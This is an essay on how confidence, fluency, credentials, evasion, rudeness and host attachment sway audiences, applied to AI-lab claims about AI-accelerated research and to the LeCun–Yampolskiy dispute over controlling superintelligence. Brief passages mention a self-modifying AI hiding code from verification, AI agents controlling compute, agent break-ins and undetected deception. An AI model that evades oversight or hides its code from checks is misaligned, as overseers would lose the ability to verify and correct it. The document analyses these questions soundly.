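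At first, 68% of those who read the statements and 69% of those who saw the videos chose the confident man. After they learned that both men had done badly, support for the man who had boasted in writing fell to 40%, but 67% still chose the man with the confident posture. A repeat with 201 people gave almost the same result, and another with 311 people and female candidates showed the same difference between words and manner.

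Tenney, Meikle and colleagues favor plausible deniability as the explanation. Nobody can prove a loud voice wrong the way they can a boast. When they tied the posture clearly to a claim about performance, the penalty for overconfidence returned. The first experiment measured reputation rather than accuracy. It also compared text with video, so the medium could account for some of the difference.

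Speakers in video podcasts and stage debates often show confidence through their voice and manner, which a transcript leaves out. A questioner can also get them to state that confidence as a claim by asking "How sure are you?"

Confidence can also grow without new evidence. Wixted and Wells (2017) describe how an eyewitness might hesitantly pick a suspect from a lineup, then hear from an officer that this was clearly the right decision. The witness is surer when next asked, and by the trial the jury sees an honest person who is certain but mistaken. Something similar could happen to an AI researcher whose tentative forecast wins applause from one audience after another. The first statement of a forecast, with its original hesitations, may therefore be a better guide than later ones.

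Speakers aren't always most persuasive when they sound as sure as possible. In a mock-trial experiment, *Expert witness confidence and juror personality* (Cramer, Brodsky and DeCoster, 2009), jurors rated an expert most credible when the expert showed moderate confidence.

### Fluent speakers

*The Doctor Fox Lecture* (Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly, 1973) is the best-known evidence that charm can replace substance. A professional actor, introduced as Dr. Fox, gave an entertaining lecture with no real content, and his audiences rated it well. The researchers claimed that an expressive speaker could make people believe they had learned something significant.

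In 2014 Peer and Babad, in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, showed the original video of the nonsense lecture to new audiences. Every sample again rated the lecture highly, but students who enjoyed it didn't believe they had learned anything from it. The more alarming conclusion, that audiences can't recognize nonsense, therefore did not replicate, though people still repeat the story as proof of it.

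Experiments with real content are more relevant to AI interviews, because most guests have something to say. *The Effect of Instructor Fluency on Students' Perceptions of Instructors*, by Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues, describes an earlier experiment with two one-minute videos. In one, an instructor explained a scientific idea smoothly to the camera. In the other, she read the same script hunched over her notes, with stumbles and awkward pauses. Students rated her teaching 4.2 out of 5 in the smooth version and 1.5 in the other. They remembered about the same amount from either video, but those who saw the smooth version had predicted they would remember twice as much as they did.

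Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues then used a 22-minute lecture and changed only the voice. The 70 students whose results they analyzed rated the fluent instructor more than one standard deviation higher for organization, preparation and effectiveness, and about 0.7 standard deviations higher for knowledge of the subject. The two groups scored 66% and 65% on the test. This time the fluent voice didn't inflate students' predictions of their scores, which averaged 62% in both groups. *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*, by Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues, used a 31-minute lecture with gestures and movement and found that fluency did raise students' confidence. So fluency sometimes makes people think they have learned more, but it hasn't reliably improved what they actually learn.

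These tests measured students' memory, not their ability to recognize a false claim. They do show that a researcher who makes a strong argument but often says "um" will seem less knowledgeable than a rival who makes the same argument smoothly.

Interviews and opening statements favor fluent speakers, because guests and debaters can rehearse. Rehearsal helps less with unexpected questions, which is one of the better reasons to let an opponent ask them. But hesitation under cross-examination is hard to interpret, since an honest witness may need a moment to think.

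The harder formats may also feel less educational than they are. Deslauriers and colleagues (2019) compared traditional lectures with classes where students worked problems out themselves. Students in the active classes learned more but felt they had learned less. If the same is true of following an argument, people may learn more from a debate that confuses them than from a podcast they find satisfying. How clear everything seemed at the end is a poor basis for choosing a format.

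### Credentials and displays of knowledge

Jurors notice when an expert knows more, but it may not change their minds. In *Differences in Expert Witness Knowledge* (2015), 136 students watched a five-minute video of a forensic psychologist testifying that a convicted murderer was likely to be violent again. In some versions, the psychologist had stronger credentials, more relevant experience and clearer explanations. Students rated this expert's knowledge higher (39.8 out of 50, against 36.0), but they didn't trust or agree with the expert more, and they liked the expert less (35.6 against 39.6). That may be because the more knowledgeable expert also claimed never to have been wrong, as far as they knew.

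The result might mean that people trust an expert mainly because a court has accepted them as one, so further credentials add little. An invitation to a respected podcast may have the same effect. Hebbel-Seeger (2026), in *Voices of Authority?!*, argues that podcast listeners can typically judge accuracy only from formal signs such as a host's titles, employer and platform. These signs help a listener decide whether somebody is worth hearing, but are much less useful for choosing between two people who both seem worth hearing. Each student saw only one expert, so the difference between a well-informed speaker and a poorly informed one might matter more in a debate, where the audience hears both.

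Some people rely more than others on signs such as credentials. Psychologists call how much someone enjoys effortful thinking their *need for cognition*. *Individual versus group decision making* reports an experiment with 32 juries, each with three students who scored high on this trait and three who scored low. Jurors counted as accurate if they sided with the expert whose research was sound. When lawyers asked only about credentials, fees and past testimony, the low scorers seemed to become less accurate during discussion, though the evidence for this was borderline (p = 0.058). When the lawyers also exposed the flaws in the weaker study, discussion made both high and low scorers more accurate.

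Talk about credentials wasn't always harmful. About 14% of jurors' comments on the experts concerned things like qualifications and pay, and juries with a larger share of such comments were more likely to reach the accurate verdict. The benefit came from jurors who already favored the stronger expert and used credentials to persuade the others. Only 13 of the 32 juries reached that verdict and the p-value was 0.048, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. If it holds, credentials help spread a sound judgment that someone has reached by other means.

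### Dodged questions

Listeners are bad at noticing when a speaker answers a different question from the one asked. In *The Artful Dodger* (2011), the psychologists Todd Rogers and Michael Norton had people watch a speaker who either answered the question or answered a related one instead. Viewers often missed the switch and thought no worse of the speaker. They even preferred a speaker who answered the wrong question fluently to one who answered the right question haltingly. Rogers and Norton argued that viewers missed the switch because they were busy deciding whether they liked the speaker. Viewers caught more dodges when the answer was far off the subject or when the question stayed on the screen.

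Evasion is easiest in a friendly interview, where listeners get no reminder of the question once the guest starts talking. When Jensen Huang answered a question about hacking by talking about the Chinese market, listeners had a good chance of noticing because Dwarkesh Patel had spent so long on the point. In cross-examination, the lawyer keeps repeating the question, which reminds listeners of it as an on-screen caption would. Podcast producers could simply add the caption.

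Dodging a question is weaker evidence against a speaker than it seems. Speakers sometimes avoid a question because they are bound by a confidentiality agreement, or because answering yes or no would mean accepting a false premise. If they give that reason, listeners can judge it.

### Rudeness

Mutz and Reeves (2005), in *The New Videomalaise*, separated opposition from hostility. They hired actors to play two candidates for Congress on a talk show and filmed each discussion twice, with the same positions and arguments. In the civil version the candidates waited their turn and conceded small points. In the uncivil one they rolled their eyes, interrupted and said things like "You're really missing the point here Neil."

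In the first experiment, 67 people watched twenty minutes of one version or the other. Those who saw the rude version trusted politicians, Congress and the political system less. Rudeness accounted for about 14% of the variation in trust in politicians, 8% for Congress and 5% for the system. It didn't make viewers value open debate any less. The loss of trust was greatest among people who avoid arguments in their own lives, and people who enjoy arguments showed no loss.

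Later research suggests a smaller effect. Van't Riet and Van Stekelenburg (2022) combined 35 studies in *The Effects of Political Incivility on Political Trust and Political Participation* and found an average drop in trust of 0.19 standard deviations. They also found some sign that journals had favored positive results. The drops in Mutz and Reeves' first experiment were about 0.4 to 0.8 on the same scale. In the combined studies, the average effect was stronger for video than for other media, and in the United States than in Europe. *Is context the key?*, an experiment in three European countries, found no significant effect on political cynicism in any of them, though uncivil conflict did reduce support for the policies under discussion. Good Authority, a political science site, adds that people outside the laboratory choose what to watch. The harm is smaller still if the people who choose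 to watch uncivil debates mostly enjoy them.

None of this measured whether viewers ended up closer to the truth. But because both candidates were equally rude, the fall in trust looks like a skepticism effect, which lowers trust in sound and unsound speakers alike. Similar experiments found no loss of trust in the news media, so the outlets that host these exchanges may be unaffected. An interviewer therefore has reason to ask hard questions politely. Otherwise, viewers who hate conflict will react to the tone, and a guest with a bad answer can complain about the treatment instead.

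### Attachment to a host

Regular podcast listeners often feel that they know a host who doesn't know them, which researchers call a *parasocial relationship*. Vilceanu (2025) analyzed more than 12,000 reviews of two long-running American podcasts and found that the host was central to listeners' sense of intimacy and trust. In a survey of 400 podcast users, Maloney Yorganci found that people who felt stronger ties to hosts also said the hosts influenced them more. This is only a correlation, and people may grow attached to hosts they already agree with.

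Fisher's *The roles of parasocial relationships, value co-creation, host-read ads, and persuasion knowledge* (2026) reports an online experiment in which attachment to the host offset the wariness people usually feel when they recognize an advertisement as an attempt to persuade them. In a 2025 survey by the podcast company Acast, which has an interest in the result, 84% of respondents said a podcaster had changed their mind about something they once believed, according to MediaPost's *Consumers Trust Podcasters More Than Influencers And Celebrities, Study Finds*. The survey didn't establish whether their new beliefs were any better.

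Most of this research is about brands and self-reported influence, not expert claims, and listeners' attachment is to the host rather than the guest. That attachment probably carries over to the guest when the host vouches for them. Lex Fridman told Huang that he was speaking "as a fan", and listeners who trust Fridman may have taken that as a recommendation. Such praise is less useful from a host who admires nearly every guest, because listeners can't use it to tell which guests are good.

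Staged debates weaken this cue because the moderator is not usually a friend of any speaker and half the speakers are there to disagree. Courts weaken it most, by excluding jurors who know the parties.

### One's own side

After a debate, supporters of both sides often think their side won. In the classic demonstration of this bias, *They Saw a Game* (1954), Albert Hastorf and Hadley Cantril showed Dartmouth and Princeton students the same film of a rough football match between their teams. The Princeton students counted more than twice as many Dartmouth fouls as the Dartmouth students did. Viewers who count dodges and weak answers in an AI debate are probably biased in much the same way.

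Rudeness seems to strengthen the effect of viewers' existing preferences. In a study of televised arguments, Mutz found that incivility lowered viewers' ratings of the person they already liked less. In a mock insanity trial that compared concurrent with traditional expert testimony, prior views mattered more than the format.

Debate can still help judges who already hold a view. In the COVID-19 experiment, debates made both mainstream and skeptical judges more accurate. These judges had to put a probability on one claim at a time, whereas someone who considers only who won can simply name their own side.

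### Using the cues

| Cue | When it is worth something | When it is worth little |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | The speaker's record shows they are sure mainly when right | Nobody has checked the record, or the confidence is all in the voice |
| Fluency | The speaker gives a direct answer to a question they could not have rehearsed | Opening statements and familiar stories |
| Credentials | Deciding whether someone is worth hearing | Choosing between two qualified experts |
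| Dodging | The speaker had a fair question and several chances to answer | The question had a false premise, or the speaker explained why they couldn't answer |
| Rudeness | It rarely bears on the claim | Both sides are rude, or the listener simply dislikes conflict |
| Trust in the host | The host often criticizes guests | The host praises almost everyone |
| A feeling that one side won | The listener can name the answer that decided it | It was the listener's side from the start |

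Several of these checks take only a few minutes. A listener can write down the question and see whether the answer addresses it. She can read a passage in the transcript, without the speaker's voice and posture, and see whether it is still convincing. If she is inclined to believe a speaker, she can look up one of the speaker's old predictions, since people tend not to check confident speakers. She can also write down her probability before listening and afterward name the statement that changed it. If she can't name one, the change probably came from the speaker's manner.

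## Two AI claims put through each format

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that AI had not significantly sped up its research as a whole. In an interview published on November 29, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The company has records that could help show whether both statements are true. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy disagree about whether people can keep control of machines smarter than themselves, and nobody has such records on that question. A format that helps resolve one of these disputes may not help much with the other.

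### Two statements from Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind made the October statement in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which covers the first of its Gemini 4 models. The company found that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", where "end-to-end" means the whole process of making a model. It also found that AI is automating some parts of the work but humans remain involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

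The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu, speaking to the Financial Times, gave much of the credit to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help scientists design, train and debug the next ones. He also credited it with the faster release schedule, which produced four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, according to Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026). He did not claim that the process runs by itself. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that AI agents already control some of the computing power used to develop the next Gemini models.

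Both statements could be true, because one is about speed and the other is about causes. Suppose each advance is harder than the last, so that without AI the lab would have progressed at only 70% of its old pace. If AI's help restores the old pace, progress hasn't accelerated, but AI accounts for 30% of it, which many people would call a major factor.

AI can also transform one stage of research and barely affect the whole. If coding takes 15% of a project's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the project takes

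0.85 + 0.15 ÷ 10 = 0.865

of the original time, so it goes only about 16% faster. That would be hard to detect in an index that jumps with each new model. Thomas Kwa, of the testing organization METR, has argued along these lines that more code need not mean proportionally faster research, though some of his colleagues disagree with his model.

The timing explains less than it seems to. The lab released three more models between Argon and the interview, but it was presumably well into developing them when it published the October report. A lab can also release four models of different sizes in five weeks without its best model improving any faster.

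The statements about Argon are harder to reconcile. In October the company attributed Argon's above-trend score to computing power and organization. By late November Kavukcuoglu was crediting AI's help for a run of models that began with Argon. He may have meant mainly the later models, or he may have changed his mind about Argon.

### Questions that would find out

A patient interviewer could get Kavukcuoglu to explain which tasks AI now does, how researchers check its work and what "major" means. But a host who hadn't read the safety report wouldn't know that his claim needed to be reconciled with it. A debate would add little, because an outside critic hasn't seen the company's data and would have to argue from the models it has published.

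A questioner with both statements in hand could do better, especially under oath. The questions below are invented for illustration.

| Question | What it would help establish |
|---|---|
| Which models does the October index cover, and when did the measurements stop? | Whether the two statements describe the same period |
| On that same index, are the models released since then above the old trend? | Whether progress has sped up |
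| Do you still attribute Argon's score to computing power and organization? | Whether the company has changed its explanation |
| How much slower would the work have gone without AI, and how did you measure that? | Whether "major factor" is a measurement or an impression |
| Who outside the company has seen the data? | Whether anyone can confirm the answers |

The order of the questions matters because, once the witness has agreed on an index and a period, a switch to a more favorable measure is easy to notice. The first three questions also have short factual answers, so the questioner can insist on getting them.

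The fourth is the hardest, and an earlier dispute shows why "how did you measure that?" is worth asking. In February 2026 Anthropic argued, partly on the basis of a staff survey, that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) replied in May that the survey was weak evidence because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". But other evidence led METR to agree that the risk was very low. An audience that watched a lawyer discredit the survey might easily have decided that the conclusion was wrong too.

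### What outsiders found at Anthropic

Even if the company answered all five questions well, the public would be relying on its word. Anthropic allowed a more direct check when it invited METR to examine its internal data. Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that details about the technology and its risks otherwise come mainly from the companies.

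Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the estimate, from August to October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. They were confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled and that guess is right, Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

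Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who had seen only the published models could have concluded that the rate of progress was unchanged, apart from a jump when Mythos arrived. The unreleased models rule out that conclusion. So in an October debate, a skeptic could have persuaded the audience of something false while arguing honestly and well from all the public evidence.

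Access also revealed a difference in wording. In August, Anthropic's public report acknowledged a large speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2", according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). A private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two. It said that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A cross-examiner could have questioned Anthropic closely about the difference, but only with access to the private version. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic, as the journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested.

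The factor of two matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, to meet the threshold, the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must plausibly be due to AI rather than something like extra computing power. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Earlier that week, Anthropic had said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Because either observing or expecting such progress is enough, a questioner would have to ask the company about each separately.

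METR's estimate also has weaknesses. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the test scores, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent messier work. At the bottom of the range, Anthropic would look much like Google DeepMind, with no significant acceleration. Differences in measurement could therefore explain part of the contrast between the two labs, and finding out how much would require the same assessment at both.

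Readers can't check the most important evidence either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Much of that material had several plausible interpretations, so the public has to trust METR's judgment. That is better than having to trust Anthropic's, since METR takes no payment from the companies and has no shares to sell. But METR depends on them for access, and Bot Mutiny reports that one member of the team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Questioning METR's staff in public about how they interpreted the ambiguous evidence would be useful, even if they couldn't show it.

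### Whether countermeasures can keep up

LeCun and Yampolskiy each made his case in an interview with Lex Fridman, and Koçak and colleagues used AI models to reconstruct both arguments. The two men agree on the current state of the technology and agree that human extinction would be unacceptable.

LeCun concludes that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can manage them, for three separate reasons. First, he argues that every breakthrough in the history of technology has led to countermeasures, in a continuing contest between the two. Second, he expects AI breakthroughs to spread quickly through the industry, so that nobody gains a lasting, decisive advantage. Third, he expects each person to have an AI assistant at least as smart as any AI trying to manipulate them.

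Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence, because the system would keep improving, modify itself and encounter malicious people. He compares such a guarantee to a perpetual motion machine. Mathematical proofs that software works as intended can approach certainty but never reach it, and a system that rewrites itself could store parts of its code where nobody had checked. He says people can recover from a mistake in computer security but get no second chance with an existential risk.

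The two arguments are structured differently, which affects how each would fare under attack. Yampolskiy's is a single chain of reasoning, so an opponent who refutes one necessary step defeats it. LeCun has three routes to his conclusion, which would survive the loss of one or even two. But if every route depends on AI improving gradually, a good objection to that premise would defeat all three. An audience that only counted successful objections would be unfair to Yampolskiy.

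Their conclusions also aren't exact opposites. Nobody can guarantee that a bridge will stand forever, but engineers manage the risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of an unrecoverable AI failure is 1% every year. The chance of getting through a century without one is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

and it goes on falling toward zero. If better countermeasures halve the yearly risk every ten years, however, the chance of never having such a failure is about 82%. Yampolskiy would be right that there is no guarantee, and LeCun could still reasonably call the risk manageable, although many people would find an 18% chance of catastrophe intolerable.

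The danger can shrink as people learn from their mistakes only if they survive the early ones, and the two men disagree about whether they would. LeCun's cat-and-mouse history applies only if people survive to build the countermeasure. The speed of progress matters for the same reason, since gradual progress makes it more likely that small failures will come before large ones.

The interviews brought out both chains of reasoning, which yes-or-no questioning would probably have broken up. A cross-examiner might ask LeCun, "Can you guarantee that a countermeasure will be ready before the first attack?" He might ask Yampolskiy, "Has any AI system ever caused a disaster that people couldn't recover from?" Nobody could honestly answer yes to either of these invented questions. Each "no" would sound like a damaging admission without helping the audience judge how likely recovery is.

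In a debate, each side would have to address the other's reasons. The organizer could set a motion on the premise they disagree about, such as "People would recover from the first serious loss of control over a superhuman AI." LeCun would need to explain why the history of countermeasures applies to an opponent that can plan around them. Yampolskiy would need to explain what in his argument corresponds to the laws of physics in his comparison, since a law of nature rules out perpetual motion machines, while his case against permanent control rests on the difficulty of perfect software. Both would also have to explain how they interpret the break-ins by AI agents in 2026. The victims recovered, which fits LeCun's view, but the systems involved were far weaker than the ones Yampolskiy fears.

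A live exchange might also shrink the dispute. Koçak and colleagues caution that their comparison doesn't necessarily reflect what two speakers would say to each other, because clarifications and concessions can remove some differences and reveal new ones. For instance, LeCun might concede that permanent guarantees are impossible, and the two sides could then discuss the more useful question of how large the remaining risk is. A vote at the end would be weak evidence of who is right. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, where debaters also had no source text to settle the matter, judges were right only 58% of the time.

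### Matching formats to claims

No experiment has put every kind of claim through all three formats, so the matches below are inferences from separate lines of evidence.

| Kind of claim | Format to try first | Main reason | What can spoil it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present fact | Close questioning backed by records | The answer is short and someone can check it | The questioner has no access to the records |
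| Forecast | Long interview, then an opponent who asks for odds and a date | The listener needs both the reasoning and something to score later | The date is decades away |
| Causal mechanism | Debate, preferably long or in writing | A rival can find the missing step and the speaker can try to supply it | Each step needs expertise to judge |
| Values | Long interview or a moderated conversation | The speaker needs room to say what they care about and why | The host shares the guest's values and never asks |
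| Motives or consistency | Cross-examination | The questioner can put old statements next to new ones | The audience takes a flaw in the speaker for a flaw in the claim |

Most real claims mix different kinds of assertion. Kavukcuoglu's "major factor" claim combines a present fact, how fast the lab is progressing, with a causal claim about why. Records could settle the first part. To settle the second, someone would have to work out what would have happened without AI, and METR called its own 80% figure substantially uncertain even after eleven weeks with the data. Once a questioner had established the pace, two researchers who had both seen the records could usefully debate the cause.

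A dispute about values can look like a dispute about facts. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the AI companion company Replika, and the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman both talked to Fridman about artificial relationships. Huberman did not contest Kuyda's evidence that AI companions reduce loneliness, but according to Koçak and colleagues, he questioned whether relief from an artificial partner is the good that people were trying to measure. Cross-examining Kuyda about her data would have missed this disagreement.

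A debate can also make compatible views look opposed. In the podcast study by Koçak and colleagues, most pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about extinction contradicted each other, but only 37% of the pairs about jobs and 26% of those about human relationships did. Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio, for example, agree that AI will eliminate jobs. They differ on two causal questions, whether the gains will go to a few people and whether displaced workers will adapt without government help. They also differ on whether the change is worth the instability. An organizer who paired an optimist and a pessimist for a debate about jobs, without first asking where they disagreed, would more often than not have two people whose conclusions were compatible.

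### An honest expert who speaks badly

The table matches formats to claims without accounting for the speaker, so some experts will be matched with a format that suits them badly. A safety researcher might have discovered why a company's test fails to detect a certain kind of deception, but hesitate, qualify everything and lose her thread when interrupted. Her claim is about a causal mechanism, which the table pairs with debate, and she would probably do badly in one. When experts with the right answer lost debates in the experiments by Khan and colleagues, the cause was often a poor choice of quotations.

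A listener can allow for a speaker's fluency. As an invented example, suppose a fluent speaker wins 80% of debates when right and 50% when wrong, while a poor speaker wins 40% when right and 20% when wrong. Suppose also that before the debate, the listener thinks the speaker is equally likely to be right or wrong.

| | Probability the speaker is right after a win | After a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent speaker | 62% | 29% |
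| Poor speaker | 67% | 43% |

A loss by the poor speaker is much weaker evidence against her claim, because she usually loses anyway. Few listeners will correct for this, since they seldom know how a speaker usually performs.

It would be better to change the format. In court, a friendly lawyer takes an expert through her evidence before the opponent begins, and a well-prepared host could do the same for the researcher in a long interview. Her critics and she could then exchange written replies, with the test results attached to hers. She would still face an opponent, which is the reason for choosing a debate, but would no longer need to think quickly in front of an audience.

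Written answers also give a dishonest expert time to compose an evasion. So the organizer might keep a short live session for simple factual questions, such as whether the expert ran the test herself and who paid for the work. She can answer those haltingly without much harm to her case.
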